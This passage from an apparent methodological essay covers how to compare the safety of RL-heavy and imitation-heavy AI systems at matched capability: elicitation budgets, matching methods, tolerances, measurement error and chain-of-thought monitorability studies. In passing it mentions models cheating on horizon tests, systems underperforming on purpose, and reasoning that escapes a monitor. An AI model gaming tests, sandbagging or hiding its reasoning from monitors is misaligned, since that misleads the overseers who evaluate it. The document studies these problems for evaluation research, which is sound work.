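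Later work disputes the conclusion that RL adds no new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model couldn't initially solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others became unsolvable, so a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight practice attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports new ability when a teacher gives a little guidance on problems slightly too hard for the model, though some of that ability may come from the teacher.

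Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found the opposite pattern to Yue and colleagues when a model could use a search tool. They trained one copy of a small model by RL and another by imitating expert solutions, using the same 200 problems. They then tested both copies and the original model on 100 questions where the result of one search supplies the query for the next. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the RL copy solved 81 questions, the original 77 and the imitation copy 73. The RL copy and the original performed about equally well with few attempts, but the RL copy did better as the number of attempts grew.

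These differences are small. The RL copy solved five questions that the original never solved and missed one that the original did solve, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that the RL copy outperformed the imitation copy is stronger. It solved nine questions that the imitation copy couldn't, while the imitation copy solved one that it couldn't, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. On mathematics without tools, the RL copy and the original each solved 84 of 100 problems, but neither copy had trained on mathematics, so this doesn't test Yue and colleagues' result.

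Two surveys take a middle position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new ones on tasks near the limit of what that model can do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites prolonged training that expanded ability on some difficult tasks and plateaued on others.

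This dispute affects what "underlying capability" means. If RL mainly teaches a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally, RL is itself a form of elicitation. A researcher who allows enough attempts or further training could find that a base model and its RL-trained version have the same underlying capability, and would match them. To avoid defining away the difference between the approaches, the researcher has to set and state limits on how many attempts and how much extra training count as elicitation.

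The right number of attempts depends on the harm, just as the right success rate for a task horizon does. A score over many attempts suits break-ins, which an attacker can retry, and a score for one attempt suits accidents such as deleting the wrong files. The researcher must also decide which of a model's submissions to count. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, most scores fell, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

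Evaluators also need to decide whether to give models feedback on their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for code that a user can run, but less so for an open question that nobody can check. It can also help a system game the scoring, as in the horizon tests where models cheated.

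### Four ways to make elicitation comparable

Giving every system the same prompts, tools and budget makes the test easy to repeat and protects the researcher from accusations of working harder for one side. But the same harness can suit one system and hamper another, as it did with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Equal token budgets also don't equalize money or time, because systems differ in price, speed and how much they write.

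The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was about what a common protocol should include. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, but only on the public games, where it had scored above 7.8% even in the official harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. His distinction between harnesses and general settings seems sensible for matching too, because a harness with the rules of the games built in would raise the score without making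 the system better at anything else.

Another option is to spend equal effort on each approach, such as two engineer-weeks and $10,000 of computing, so that each system can have a harness that suits it. This requires discipline, because testers tend to concentrate on the systems they find most interesting. In its original horizon study, as Starace describes it, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. Equal effort also doesn't correct for differences in existing know-how. If engineers have spent years learning to build harnesses for RL-heavy agents, two weeks of work will probably improve R2 more than an imitation-heavy system.

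Best effort means working on each system until nobody can improve its score. If it succeeds, both gaps are close to zero and the bias disappears. It is the right standard for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do. In practice, effort and cost will differ between systems, and developers try hardest with their own. The result may also describe a configuration no ordinary customer uses, so a buyer should prefer the products' normal settings.

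The most informative method is to measure capability over a wide range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the resulting curves and comparing models at matched budgets. In the invented example below, the P systems lose 2 points each at the smallest budget, while R2 loses 10 points at the smallest budget and gains 5 at the largest. To isolate the effect on the match, the example keeps unsafe actions constant for R2 (at 3.5) and for the P systems.

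*Invented data*

| Token budget | P1, P2 and P3 scores | R2 score | Unsafe actions of R2's match | Safety difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 48, 58, 68 | 55 | 2.7 | +0.8 |
| 1 million | 50, 60, 70 | 65 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 million | 50, 60, 70 | 70 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

A report at only one of these budgets could support any conclusion, depending on which budget was chosen. The whole curve shows that the RL-heavy system makes better use of a large budget. It also shows that R2's score is still rising at 10 million tokens, so the result hasn't settled. In a real comparison, the researcher would also repeat the safety test at each budget.

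Curves are expensive to produce, and each applies only to the harness used to produce it. Astra's results would give a steep curve in one harness and an almost flat one in the other. A reasonable compromise is to run a common protocol over several budgets, then give each approach the same limited effort to improve on that protocol. If the safety difference changes little, elicitation probably doesn't explain it. If the difference changes sign, the researcher needs to report both results.

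### When to stop, and how fine-tuning can help

Researchers can nearly always find something else to improve, so they need a stopping rule that applies equally to both approaches. One workable rule begins with basic elicitation (instructions, suitable tools and a way to handle long tasks) and then sorts the remaining failures by how easily further work could fix them:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a badly formatted tool call, or an agent that submits unchecked work with most of its budget unspent. The researcher fixes these even when they first appear in the final test.
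- A real limitation has no obvious fix, as when a system reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The researcher tries to improve these on a separate set of practice tasks but leaves any that remain in the final test.
- A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Careful checking, for example, prevents mistakes but can use up the budget. The researcher can fix these or leave them, but must make the same choice for both systems.

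The researcher can stop working on the practice tasks when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or after they have fixed the five most important causes if doing so only brings out new ones. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test suggests that the harness has become too specialised. Sorting failures into these categories takes judgement, so it helps if the person doing it doesn't know which approach produced each transcript.

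A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so counting them as failures understates its capability. But removing them also changes the safety outcome. A researcher comparing released products should therefore leave refusals in place for the main match, then repeat the match with refused tasks counted as successes. If the concern is that someone will steal a model and retrain it, both the capability and safety tests should use the retrained copy.

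Fine-tuning can also reveal ability that prompts have missed. If a few dozen examples of the right format raise a base model's score by 15 points, they probably taught it how to show an ability it already had. Fine-tuning can do the same for a system that was underperforming on purpose, provided the training data includes correct solutions. If fine-tuning raises the score a lot for one approach and not at all for the other, that is strong evidence that their elicitation gaps were unequal.

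The fine-tuning check can underestimate or overestimate an elicitation gap. Zhai and colleagues trained a copy of a model to imitate expert solutions, and it solved fewer of the chained-search questions than the original, so fine-tuning can lower a score instead of revealing hidden ability. Too much training causes the opposite error. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can give a model new reasoning patterns, and a gain of that kind isn't an elicitation gap. The researcher should therefore use few examples, give both approaches the same number, and test on tasks unlike the ones in training. Outsiders can't run this check on many closed models because they can't fine-tune them.

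### Putting bounds on the result

Even a careful researcher won't know the remaining gaps exactly, but can work out how much they could change the answer. Rearranging the formula gives

*D* = *D*ₘ − *s* × (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₚ).

The simplest use of this is to find the difference in gaps that would reduce the result to zero, which is *D*ₘ / *s*.

| Matching variable | Measured difference | Unsafe actions per unit | What would reduce the difference to zero |
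|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0 | 0.1 per point | Already zero |
| Task horizon | −0.5 | 1.0 per doubling | A gap half a doubling larger for the P systems |
| Paid-task win rate | +1.0 | 0.1 per point | A gap 10 points larger for R2 |

The horizon result is fragile. Half a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, so the result would vanish if better elicitation raised P3's horizon from 2 hours to 2.8 and left R2's unchanged. The result for paid work is less fragile but still not secure, because one prompt about formatting raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 points, half the increase that would make this result vanish.

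If the gaps are known only within a range, so is the corrected safety difference. Suppose further elicitation raises R2's benchmark score by 6 points and its partner's by 1, so the gaps are at least that large. Suppose also that fine-tuning and other teams' best results make gaps above 10 points for R2 and 4 points for its partner unlikely. R2's gap is then larger than its partner's by between 6 − 4 = 2 and 10 − 1 = 9 points. At 0.1 unsafe actions per point, the measured difference of zero becomes a range from −0.9 to −0.2, and R2, the RL-heavy system, is safer throughout that range.

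This conclusion also depends on *s* and *λ*. If a weaker harness lowers unsafe actions as well as scores, the correction is multiplied by 1 − *λ*. Letting *λ* take any value from 0 to 1 widens the range to between −0.9 and 0. If the slope could be as low as −0.05, the upper end rises to 0.05 × 9 = +0.45, and the researcher can no longer say which approach is safer. Random measurement error would widen the range further.

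## Pairing the systems and reporting the result

Once researchers have chosen and measured a matching variable, they can compare safety in three ways. Nearest-pair matching compares each RL-heavy system with the imitation-heavy system closest to it on that variable. Interpolation estimates how an imitation-heavy system at exactly the same level would behave, using the imitation-heavy systems just above and below that level. Regression fits a line through all the systems.

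### Nearest pairs, interpolation and regression

Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, reviews the statistical literature and considers nearest-neighbour matching generally the most effective method for choosing cases to follow up. This suits a laboratory that has capability scores for many systems but only enough money to run a long safety test on a few. Each pair also consists of two real systems, so the researcher can read what each one did.

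The nearest system may still have a very different benchmark score. In the running example, R2 scores 65 on the benchmark, 5 points from both P2 and P3. Pairing R2 with P2 gives a safety difference of +0.5, and pairing it with P3 gives −0.5.

When several systems share the same closest match, the result can also depend on the order of pairing. For example, two RL-heavy systems might score 64 and 66, and two imitation-heavy systems 60 and 65. A researcher who starts with the 64 pairs it with the 65, which leaves the 66 with a partner 6 points away. Starting with the 66 instead reduces the largest gap to 4 points.

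*Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* reran one matching procedure 1,000 times on simulated data, changing only the random seed. With 500 cases, the estimated odds ratio (the odds of the outcome with treatment divided by the odds without) ranged from 0.53 to 10.00, with the middle half between 1.11 and 1.67. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* warns that researchers could pick the seed that gives the answer they want. Comparisons of AI systems usually include few enough systems that the researcher can list every acceptable pairing and report the range of results.

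Interpolation is the better method when a ladder of similar systems extends above and below the system of interest. The rungs can be separate models, like P1 to P3, or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training. Checkpoints are easy to produce, so a laboratory can have many closely spaced rungs.

Interpolation assumes that safety changes steadily between rungs. A researcher can test this by leaving out a middle rung and predicting its result from its neighbours. Interpolating between P1 and P3 gives 3.0 unsafe actions for P2, which matches the number P2 takes. If P2 had taken 3.6, the change would not be steady, and the researcher would need more rungs near R2 before trusting the estimate.

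Regression uses every system, which helps when the scores are noisy and no single pair is reliable. It works badly when the two groups are far apart, because the fitted line then has to estimate results where one group has no systems. Stuart cites Rubin's guideline that the group means should differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations, and that one group's variance should be between half and twice the other's. The R systems average 65 on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10, and the P systems average 60, so the means are 0.5 standard deviations apart, twice the limit. On task horizon, measured in doublings, they are one standard deviation apart.

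In an invented example, unsafe actions under both approaches stay at 3.0 up to a benchmark score of 70 and jump to 5.0 at 75. The approaches are equally safe at equal capability, but only R3 scores above the jump. A regression with one slope for both groups attributes part of R3's increase to its training approach and gives a difference of +0.4. Interpolation correctly gives a difference of zero for R1 and R2 but gives no estimate for R3.

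Stuart recommends combining the methods: match first, then use regression to correct the small differences that remain.

### How close is close enough

A tolerance is the largest mismatch the researcher will accept. It should reflect how much the mismatch could change the safety result. If each unit of the matching variable adds *s* unsafe actions, and the researcher will accept an error of *δ*, the tolerance is

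*t* = *δ* / |*s*|.

At 0.1 unsafe actions per benchmark point, a 3-point mismatch is worth 0.3 unsafe actions, which is more than half of the +0.5 difference at equal compute. Limiting the error to 0.1 gives these tolerances for the running example:

| Matching variable | Unsafe actions per unit | Largest acceptable mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.0 per quadrupling | A factor of 1.15 |
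| Benchmark score | 0.1 per point | 1 point |
| Task horizon | 1.0 per doubling | A factor of 1.07 |
| Paid-task win rate | 0.1 per point | 1 point |

Medical and social researchers more often set the tolerance by how widely the cases vary. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* gives a common recommendation of 0.2 standard deviations, applied to a transformed estimate of each case's probability of receiving the treatment. Under this kind of rule, adding some very weak and very strong systems would widen the tolerance, even though a 3-point mismatch would matter as much as before.

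To set a tolerance in units of the safety outcome, the researcher needs some safety data to estimate the slope *s*. Stuart, however, wants researchers to finish matching before they look at outcomes, and has the same reservation about a related method that matches cases on their predicted outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to estimate *s* from older systems, or from other systems within one approach, without comparing the two approaches. If *s* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 per point, the researcher should use 0.2, which allows a mismatch of half a point.

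Significance tests are a poor way to judge a match. Two systems' scores may not differ significantly just because the systems were tested on few tasks. Stuart describes an example in which randomly discarding cases seemed to improve a match because it shrank the sample. The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon is so wide that many systems much weaker or stronger than it would pass a significance test.

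The safety test has sampling error too. If unsafe actions occur independently and each system runs 1,000 tasks, the difference between R2's 3.5 and P3's 4.0 has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7. Reducing that margin to 0.5 takes about 11,500 tasks per system. A researcher who can run only 1,000 gains little from narrowing the tolerance from 3 points to 1.

### Equal scores and unequal capability

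Every capability score depends partly on luck, such as which questions the benchmark includes. When a system from a generally weaker group ties with one from a generally stronger group, the weaker group's system has probably had better luck. On a new test, each score would tend to move towards its own group's average. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, biases a match even if the testers treat both systems identically.

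Let a system's score be *x* = *c* + *e*, where *c* is its underlying capability and *e* is luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to *c*. (For simplicity, the elicitation gaps are zero.) The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in capability:

*r* = Var(*c*) / (Var(*c*) + Var(*e*)).

Within one approach, the line that best predicts capability from score has a slope of Cov(*c*, *x*) / Var(*x*). Because luck is unrelated to capability, Cov(*c*, *x*) equals Var(*c*), and the slope is *r*. The line passes through the group's average, *m*, so

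expected capability = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) = *rx* + (1 − *r*)*m*.

This is Kelley's formula, which psychologists use to estimate a person's true ability from a test score. For an RL-heavy and an imitation-heavy system with the same score, *rx* cancels, and the expected difference in capability is

(1 − *r*)(*m*ᵣ − *m*ₚ).

If the reliability is 0.8 and the group averages are 5 points apart, as they are on the benchmark in the running example, the RL-heavy system is on average 0.2 × 5 = 1 point more capable than its partner. This adds about 0.1 unsafe actions per 100 tasks to the difference. If the reliability is 0.6 and the averages are 20 points apart, the RL-heavy system is on average 0.4 × 20 = 8 points more capable, which adds about 0.8 unsafe actions. An RL-heavy approach with no effect on safety at a given capability would then look clearly less safe.

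In *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024) simulated two groups of 50,000 people with average true scores of 60 and 40 and a reliability of 0.5. Among people with observed scores between 48 and 52, true scores averaged 54.91 in the stronger group and 44.94 in the weaker one, almost exactly the 10-point gap the formula predicts.

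Matching on a noisy score is still better than not matching, at least in a simple model. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) studies how a change of school principal affects pupils' results. In its simplest model, comparing the groups without matching gives a bias equal to the slope times the difference in group means. Matching on a measure with reliability *r* multiplies that bias by 1 − *r*, so matching on a score with a reliability of 0.6 removes 60% of the bias from unequal capability.

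The formula assumes that the best prediction of capability is a straight line, which is true if capability and luck both follow a bell curve. It also assumes that scores are equally reliable under both approaches and that the systems are typical of their groups. With three systems on each side, the group averages are rough estimates. If the averages are equal, the bias disappears. Thorndike (1942) made this point about school classes, arguing that regression should affect all the groups in the same way when they come from equivalent populations.

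A benchmark's reliability depends on how much the tested systems vary in capability. If the standard deviation is 3 points for luck and 10 for capability, the reliability is 100 / 109, or 0.92. Among frontier systems whose capabilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same benchmark has a reliability of 0.5. The researcher therefore needs to know the reliability within each approach, over the range of systems being compared.

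*Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) explains that any correction for measurement error requires extra data on how the measured value relates to the true one, such as a second measurement on at least some cases. For AI systems, that could mean running a new set of questions of the same kind and difficulty.

Kahneman (1965) recommended matching groups on true scores rather than observed ones, and Kelley's formula estimates the true scores. Suppose the RL-heavy group averages 70, the imitation-heavy group averages 50, and the reliability is 0.6. If a system from each group scores 60, the expected capability is 64 for the RL-heavy system and 56 for the imitation-heavy one. The right match for the RL-heavy system is an imitation-heavy system that scored about 73, because its expected capability is also 64.

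But a score of 73 is far above that group's average of 50. Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, found that Kelley's estimates can be substantially biased for extreme cases, and the most capable system under an approach is often an extreme case. Switching to regression doesn't avoid the problem either. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, found that adjusting for noisy variables can produce far too many false positives.

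A simpler remedy is to choose the pair using one test and then measure both systems again on new questions. The second scores didn't influence the choice, so luck on the first test doesn't bias them. If the systems average 64 and 56 over several new tests, the researcher can subtract 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 from the safety difference. This corrects only for luck that changes between tests, not for a persistent problem such as a harness that always lowers one system's score.

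### When one approach has no system at the right level

R3 scores 75 on the benchmark, 5 points above the best P system, and its four-hour horizon is twice P3's. R3 does have a match on paid work, where its 35% win rate lies between P2's 30% and P3's 40%, but that isn't a good reason to change the matching variable. If the harm comes from long unattended work, the researcher still needs to match on horizon.

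The safest response is to restrict the horizon comparison to systems between one and two hours and make no claim about R3. Stuart points out that discarding treated cases may change the group to which the results apply, while discarding unsuitable comparison cases may do no harm. For a question about the RL-heavy systems, dropping P1 does no harm, but dropping R3 removes the most capable system, which may be the one people most want to know about.

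Extrapolation keeps R3 in the comparison by extending the P line. If the slope continues unchanged, R3's difference is 0 on benchmarks and −0.5 on task horizon. But nobody has observed the slope beyond P3, and letting it vary by half in either direction gives a range from −0.25 to +0.25 on benchmarks and from −1.0 to 0 on horizon. A researcher who extrapolates should report a range like this instead of a single figure.

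Extrapolating downwards can fail more obviously. A new approach may have only weak systems, perhaps because nobody has spent much on it. The P line falls to zero unsafe actions at 30 benchmark points and gives a negative number below that. Older imitation-heavy systems might be weak enough to match, but they probably had different data and less safety training. Even a good match would tell us little about stronger systems, because weak ones may rarely get far enough into a task to do harm.

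A laboratory can also train the system missing from the pair, which is the most direct solution but also the most expensive. If the trend continues, an imitation-heavy system trained with four times P3's compute would have a four-hour horizon.

Stopping R3's training early is much cheaper, but the resulting checkpoint may not resemble a finished system. Developers often do safety training near the end, so an early checkpoint may have had none. Habits such as gaming the score may develop only once a system is capable enough to find the loopholes. Researchers can check for such differences by stopping R3's training when its score reaches 65, the same as R2's. If the checkpoint takes about 3.5 unsafe actions, as R2 does, early stopping is a reasonable substitute at that level. If it takes 5.0, the checkpoint is a poor guide to finished systems.

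Developers can instead change the training so that one approach loses less capability. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares RL with supervised training, a form of imitation, for teaching models to assess what they can do. A follow-up on two model sizes tests whether RL's advantage persists when supervised training preserves capability better. In one version, the researchers mixed the self-assessment examples one to one with problem-solving practice. The mixing makes lost capability a less likely explanation for any remaining difference, but it also changes what the supervised models learned from.

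### Matching on several variables at once

Each variable misses something, but exact matches quickly run out when systems must match on all of them. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other and found only 23 pairs with the same values on six variables. In the running example, R2 matches P2 on compute and P3 on task horizon. No system on the P ladder can match R2 on both, because compute and horizon rise together along that ladder.

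Combining the variables into one score avoids this problem but requires weights. Measured in steps up the P ladder, R2 is 0.5 steps above P2 on benchmarks and 1 step above it on horizon. If horizon has weight *w* and benchmarks have weight 1 − *w*, R2's combined lead is 0.5 + 0.5*w*, and the safety difference is

*D* = 0.5 − (0.5 + 0.5*w*) = −0.5*w*.

The data can't determine *w*. On both ladders, an extra 10 benchmark points always comes with one doubling of horizon, so a regression with both variables would have no unique solution. The researcher has to choose the weights based on an understanding of how the harm occurs.

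Joint adjustment is more useful when several tests measure the same ability with independent errors. Averaging two such tests, each with a reliability of 0.6, gives a combined reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. With group averages 20 points apart, the hidden capability gap falls from 8 points to 5. If both tests have identical errors, perhaps because they share a faulty harness, the gap stays at 8. *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (2017) found the same pattern in simulations, where bias fell as the true values became more correlated and rose as the errors became more correlated.

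Adding a contaminated variable makes a clean match worse. R2's horizon is 2 hours, but it would be 1.4 hours if every run with an unsafe deletion counted as a failure. The clean horizon puts R2 one step above P2 and gives a difference of −0.5. The contaminated horizon puts R2 half a step above P2. Averaging the two reduces the lead to 0.75 steps and changes the difference to −0.25.

Regression can make this worse because it gives more weight to variables that predict the safety outcome well, and a contaminated score predicts it well because it records some of the same behaviour. Errors that affect both variables also make the result look more certain than it is. In simulations, *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) found that uncorrected confidence intervals generally contained the true value less often than they should have.

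With few systems, the practical approach is to match on the variable closest to the harm and then report how the pair compares on the others. Stuart similarly suggests that studies with small samples match on a few variables known to affect the outcome, check the rest, and add any that remain badly unbalanced. For AI systems, the researcher should add an unbalanced variable only if it is free of contamination and relevant to the harm.

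### Systems from the same developer

If one developer made P1, P2 and P3, they probably share training data, safety training and staff, and so aren't three independent observations of the imitation-heavy approach. They provide good evidence about how safety changes with capability at that developer, but much weaker evidence about the approach in general.

A standard formula gives the number of independent systems that a sample is worth. With *n* systems, *b* from each developer, and a correlation of *ρ* between the safety results of systems from the same developer, it is

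*n* / (1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*).

If twelve systems come from three developers, four from each, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.6, the twelve provide about as much information as 4.3 independent systems (12 / 2.8). Treating them as twelve independent systems would make the margin of error about 40% too small. The 0.6 is an assumption, but the audit of agent-safety benchmarks found sizeable safety differences between organisations even after adjusting for capability.

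If every RL-heavy system comes from one developer and every imitation-heavy system from another, no statistical method can separate the effect of the training approach from that of the developer, and running more tests or adding checkpoints doesn't help. Stuart gives the example of a study in which all the adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, so the effects of drugs and drink can't be separated.

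Even with a few more developers, a difference between the approaches could easily arise by chance. With three developers using each approach, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. By chance alone, all three RL-heavy developers would have less safe systems than all three imitation-heavy ones, or the reverse, 10% of the time. With four developers on each side, this would happen about 3% of the time. Small samples can also mislead in less extreme ways. In the same audit, a correlation between two safety benchmarks vanished when more models were added.

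The strongest evidence comes from developers that have used both approaches, because comparing systems from the same developer removes the effect of whatever those systems share. Suppose the RL-heavy systems were less safe than the others at all six such developers. If the training approach made no difference, the chance of six results in the same direction would again be about 3%. Where this comparison isn't possible, the researcher should repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. If the conclusion depends on a single developer, it may be a finding about that developer rather than about the training approach.

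### What to report

The running example gives four different results, so a researcher who sees the safety data first can choose the variable that produces the answer they prefer. Stuart advises keeping outcomes out of the matching process even when they are already available, because this prevents both such a choice and the suspicion of one. This is difficult for commercial systems, whose safety and capability scores often appear in the same announcement. A colleague can list the capability scores alone, and the researcher can publish the matching rule before requesting the safety results.

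The report should include enough information for a reader to redo the match. The entries below use the running example, with invented details where the example doesn't supply them.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the approaches differ in unsafe actions on long unattended tasks when their systems are equally capable? |
| Matching variable | 50% task horizon, fixed and published before anyone saw the safety data |
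| Elicitation | Same tools and budget limits, equal tuning effort, same configuration in both tests |
| Tolerance | A factor of 1.07 in horizon, worth 0.1 unsafe actions; R2 and P3 match exactly |
| Overlap | One to two hours; R3 excluded |
| Result | R2 takes 0.5 fewer unsafe actions per 100 tasks than P3, with a 95% margin of 0.4 from 20,000 tasks each |
| Rival variables | No difference on benchmarks; R2 takes 1.0 more on paid work |
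| Independence | One developer per approach, so the result may reflect the developers |
| What would reverse it | Better elicitation that raises P3's horizon by more than a factor of 1.4 and leaves R2's unchanged |

The margin covers only sampling error in the safety test. Errors in the horizons need a separate calculation, and accounting for them could easily widen the range to include zero.

When matching on a different variable changes the answer, the researcher shouldn't average the results. The system matched to R2 on paid work has a much shorter horizon than R2, so a reader concerned about long unattended tasks should prefer the horizon-matched result. A client who wants to know which system is safer for the same quality of paid work should use the result matched on paid work.

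## Published comparisons and what their matching variable did to the result

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a large model that reasons briefly with a small model that reasons at length, holding their benchmark scores equal. One of the four matches in the running example also holds benchmark scores equal, but it compares imitation with RL. The paper's safety outcome is *monitorability*, or how well a second model (the monitor) can tell from a system's written reasoning what the system did, such as gaming a test.

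OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute (compute for the initial imitation phase) spanned a factor of 100, then trained each with RL on the same maths, science and coding problems. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort. The matching variable was the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (competition maths) and Codeforces (programming contests), interpolated between effort levels. The outcome was the monitor's accuracy when a behaviour occurred multiplied by its accuracy when the behaviour did not occur, so a monitor with accuracies of 80% and 90% scores 0.72.

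At equal pass rates, the smaller model was generally easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. The two models resemble those in the thought experiment about modular addition, in which a commenter preferred the small model that had to reason in writing. OpenAI's match is fairer than the one in the thought experiment because both models were trained with the same RL and both reasoned in writing.

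The small model's advantage requires extra compute at inference. Suppose the large model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20,000 tokens to reach the same score, it uses 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. With that much compute, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and probably scored higher.

Matching on inference compute would therefore compare the small model at 20,000 tokens with the large one at 2,000. This shows a buyer with a fixed running budget what each model offers. OpenAI also reports this comparison. The small model is still much easier to monitor, as it was when the models were matched on capability, but it is now slightly less capable than the large one, a loss OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Neither comparison accounts for the time a user spends waiting for the longer answer.

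Changing the capability tests could also change the size of the small model's advantage. OpenAI warns that its three tests resemble the problems in its RL training. If large models do better on unfamiliar tasks, matching on those tasks would mean running the large model at an even lower reasoning effort. Models are harder to monitor when they reason less, so the small model's advantage would grow. It would shrink if small models did better. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

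### Monitorability during RL training

OpenAI also followed two of its frontier RL runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, so OpenAI concludes that RL at current scales doesn't materially reduce it. OpenAI reports no capability match for this analysis. A later checkpoint has had more training compute and is presumably more capable, so the result is closer to a total effect. That is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't establish whether an RL-heavy system is easier to monitor than an equally capable system with less RL. If the models' reasoning got longer during training, the extra length would have made them easier to monitor and might have offset some harm from RL.

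Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) asked in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* whether gains in monitorability are a by-product of capability. They used RL to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on problems with checkable answers. Most of their tests add a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor chose a particular wrong answer. A monitor then reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the model.

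The gains below are averages over both models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training problems | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best checkpoint in each run, so some of the early gain is luck, and later checkpoints are compared with that inflated score. The true difference between the two phases is probably smaller than the table suggests.

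Xiong and colleagues correlated capability with monitorability across checkpoints rather than matching on capability. The correlation was weak, and its sign varied. In the smaller model, it was positive for maths and often negative elsewhere. In the larger model, it was negative for maths and more strongly positive for code. They conclude that better reasoning performance doesn't imply more transparent reasoning.

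The choice of capability measure wouldn't matter if the slope *s* were near zero here, but a weak correlation across checkpoints doesn't establish that it is. Capability kept rising through most runs while monitorability levelled off, and instruction-following practice made the smaller model easier to monitor but worse at its tasks. Such patterns can produce a weak overall correlation even if capability matters at some stages of training.

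One of their experiments shows where matching by performance would help. They trained the smaller model for 400 steps on easy, medium or hard maths problems, and average monitorability was 0.39, 0.36 and 0.21. The model trained on hard problems also performed much worse. A researcher could compare it with an earlier checkpoint from the easy run that performs equally badly. Because monitorability tends to rise early in training, that checkpoint would probably score below 0.39, which would shrink the 0.18 gap between the two runs.

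Capability explains less of the effect of maximum response length. Doubling it during training, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps the monitor, because OpenAI varied the length at inference, not during training.

Matching on compute could change the result for the best-scoring recipe, which was 600 steps of mixed problems followed by 600 of instruction following. Its peak monitorability was 0.639 in the larger model and 0.566 in the smaller one, compared with 0.633 and 0.500 for mixing everything from the start. But the two-stage recipe trained for 50% longer than the mixed run, which had only 800 steps, and this also gave it more chances to produce a high peak. Its lead of 0.006 in the larger model is far too small to show an advantage at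 equal compute.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes the match

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its safety training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with SafeLoRA, one of the methods proposed to prevent this. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. SafeLoRA then adjusts updates that appear to conflict with the model's safety training. Both are forms of imitation, but comparing them raises the same matching problem as comparing imitation with RL.

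For each combination of model and task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the LoRA checkpoint with the highest task accuracy from 20 checkpoints, which covered four settings and five epochs. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the fewest harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, as percentages, with accuracy before harmful answers.

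| Task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Science questions | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
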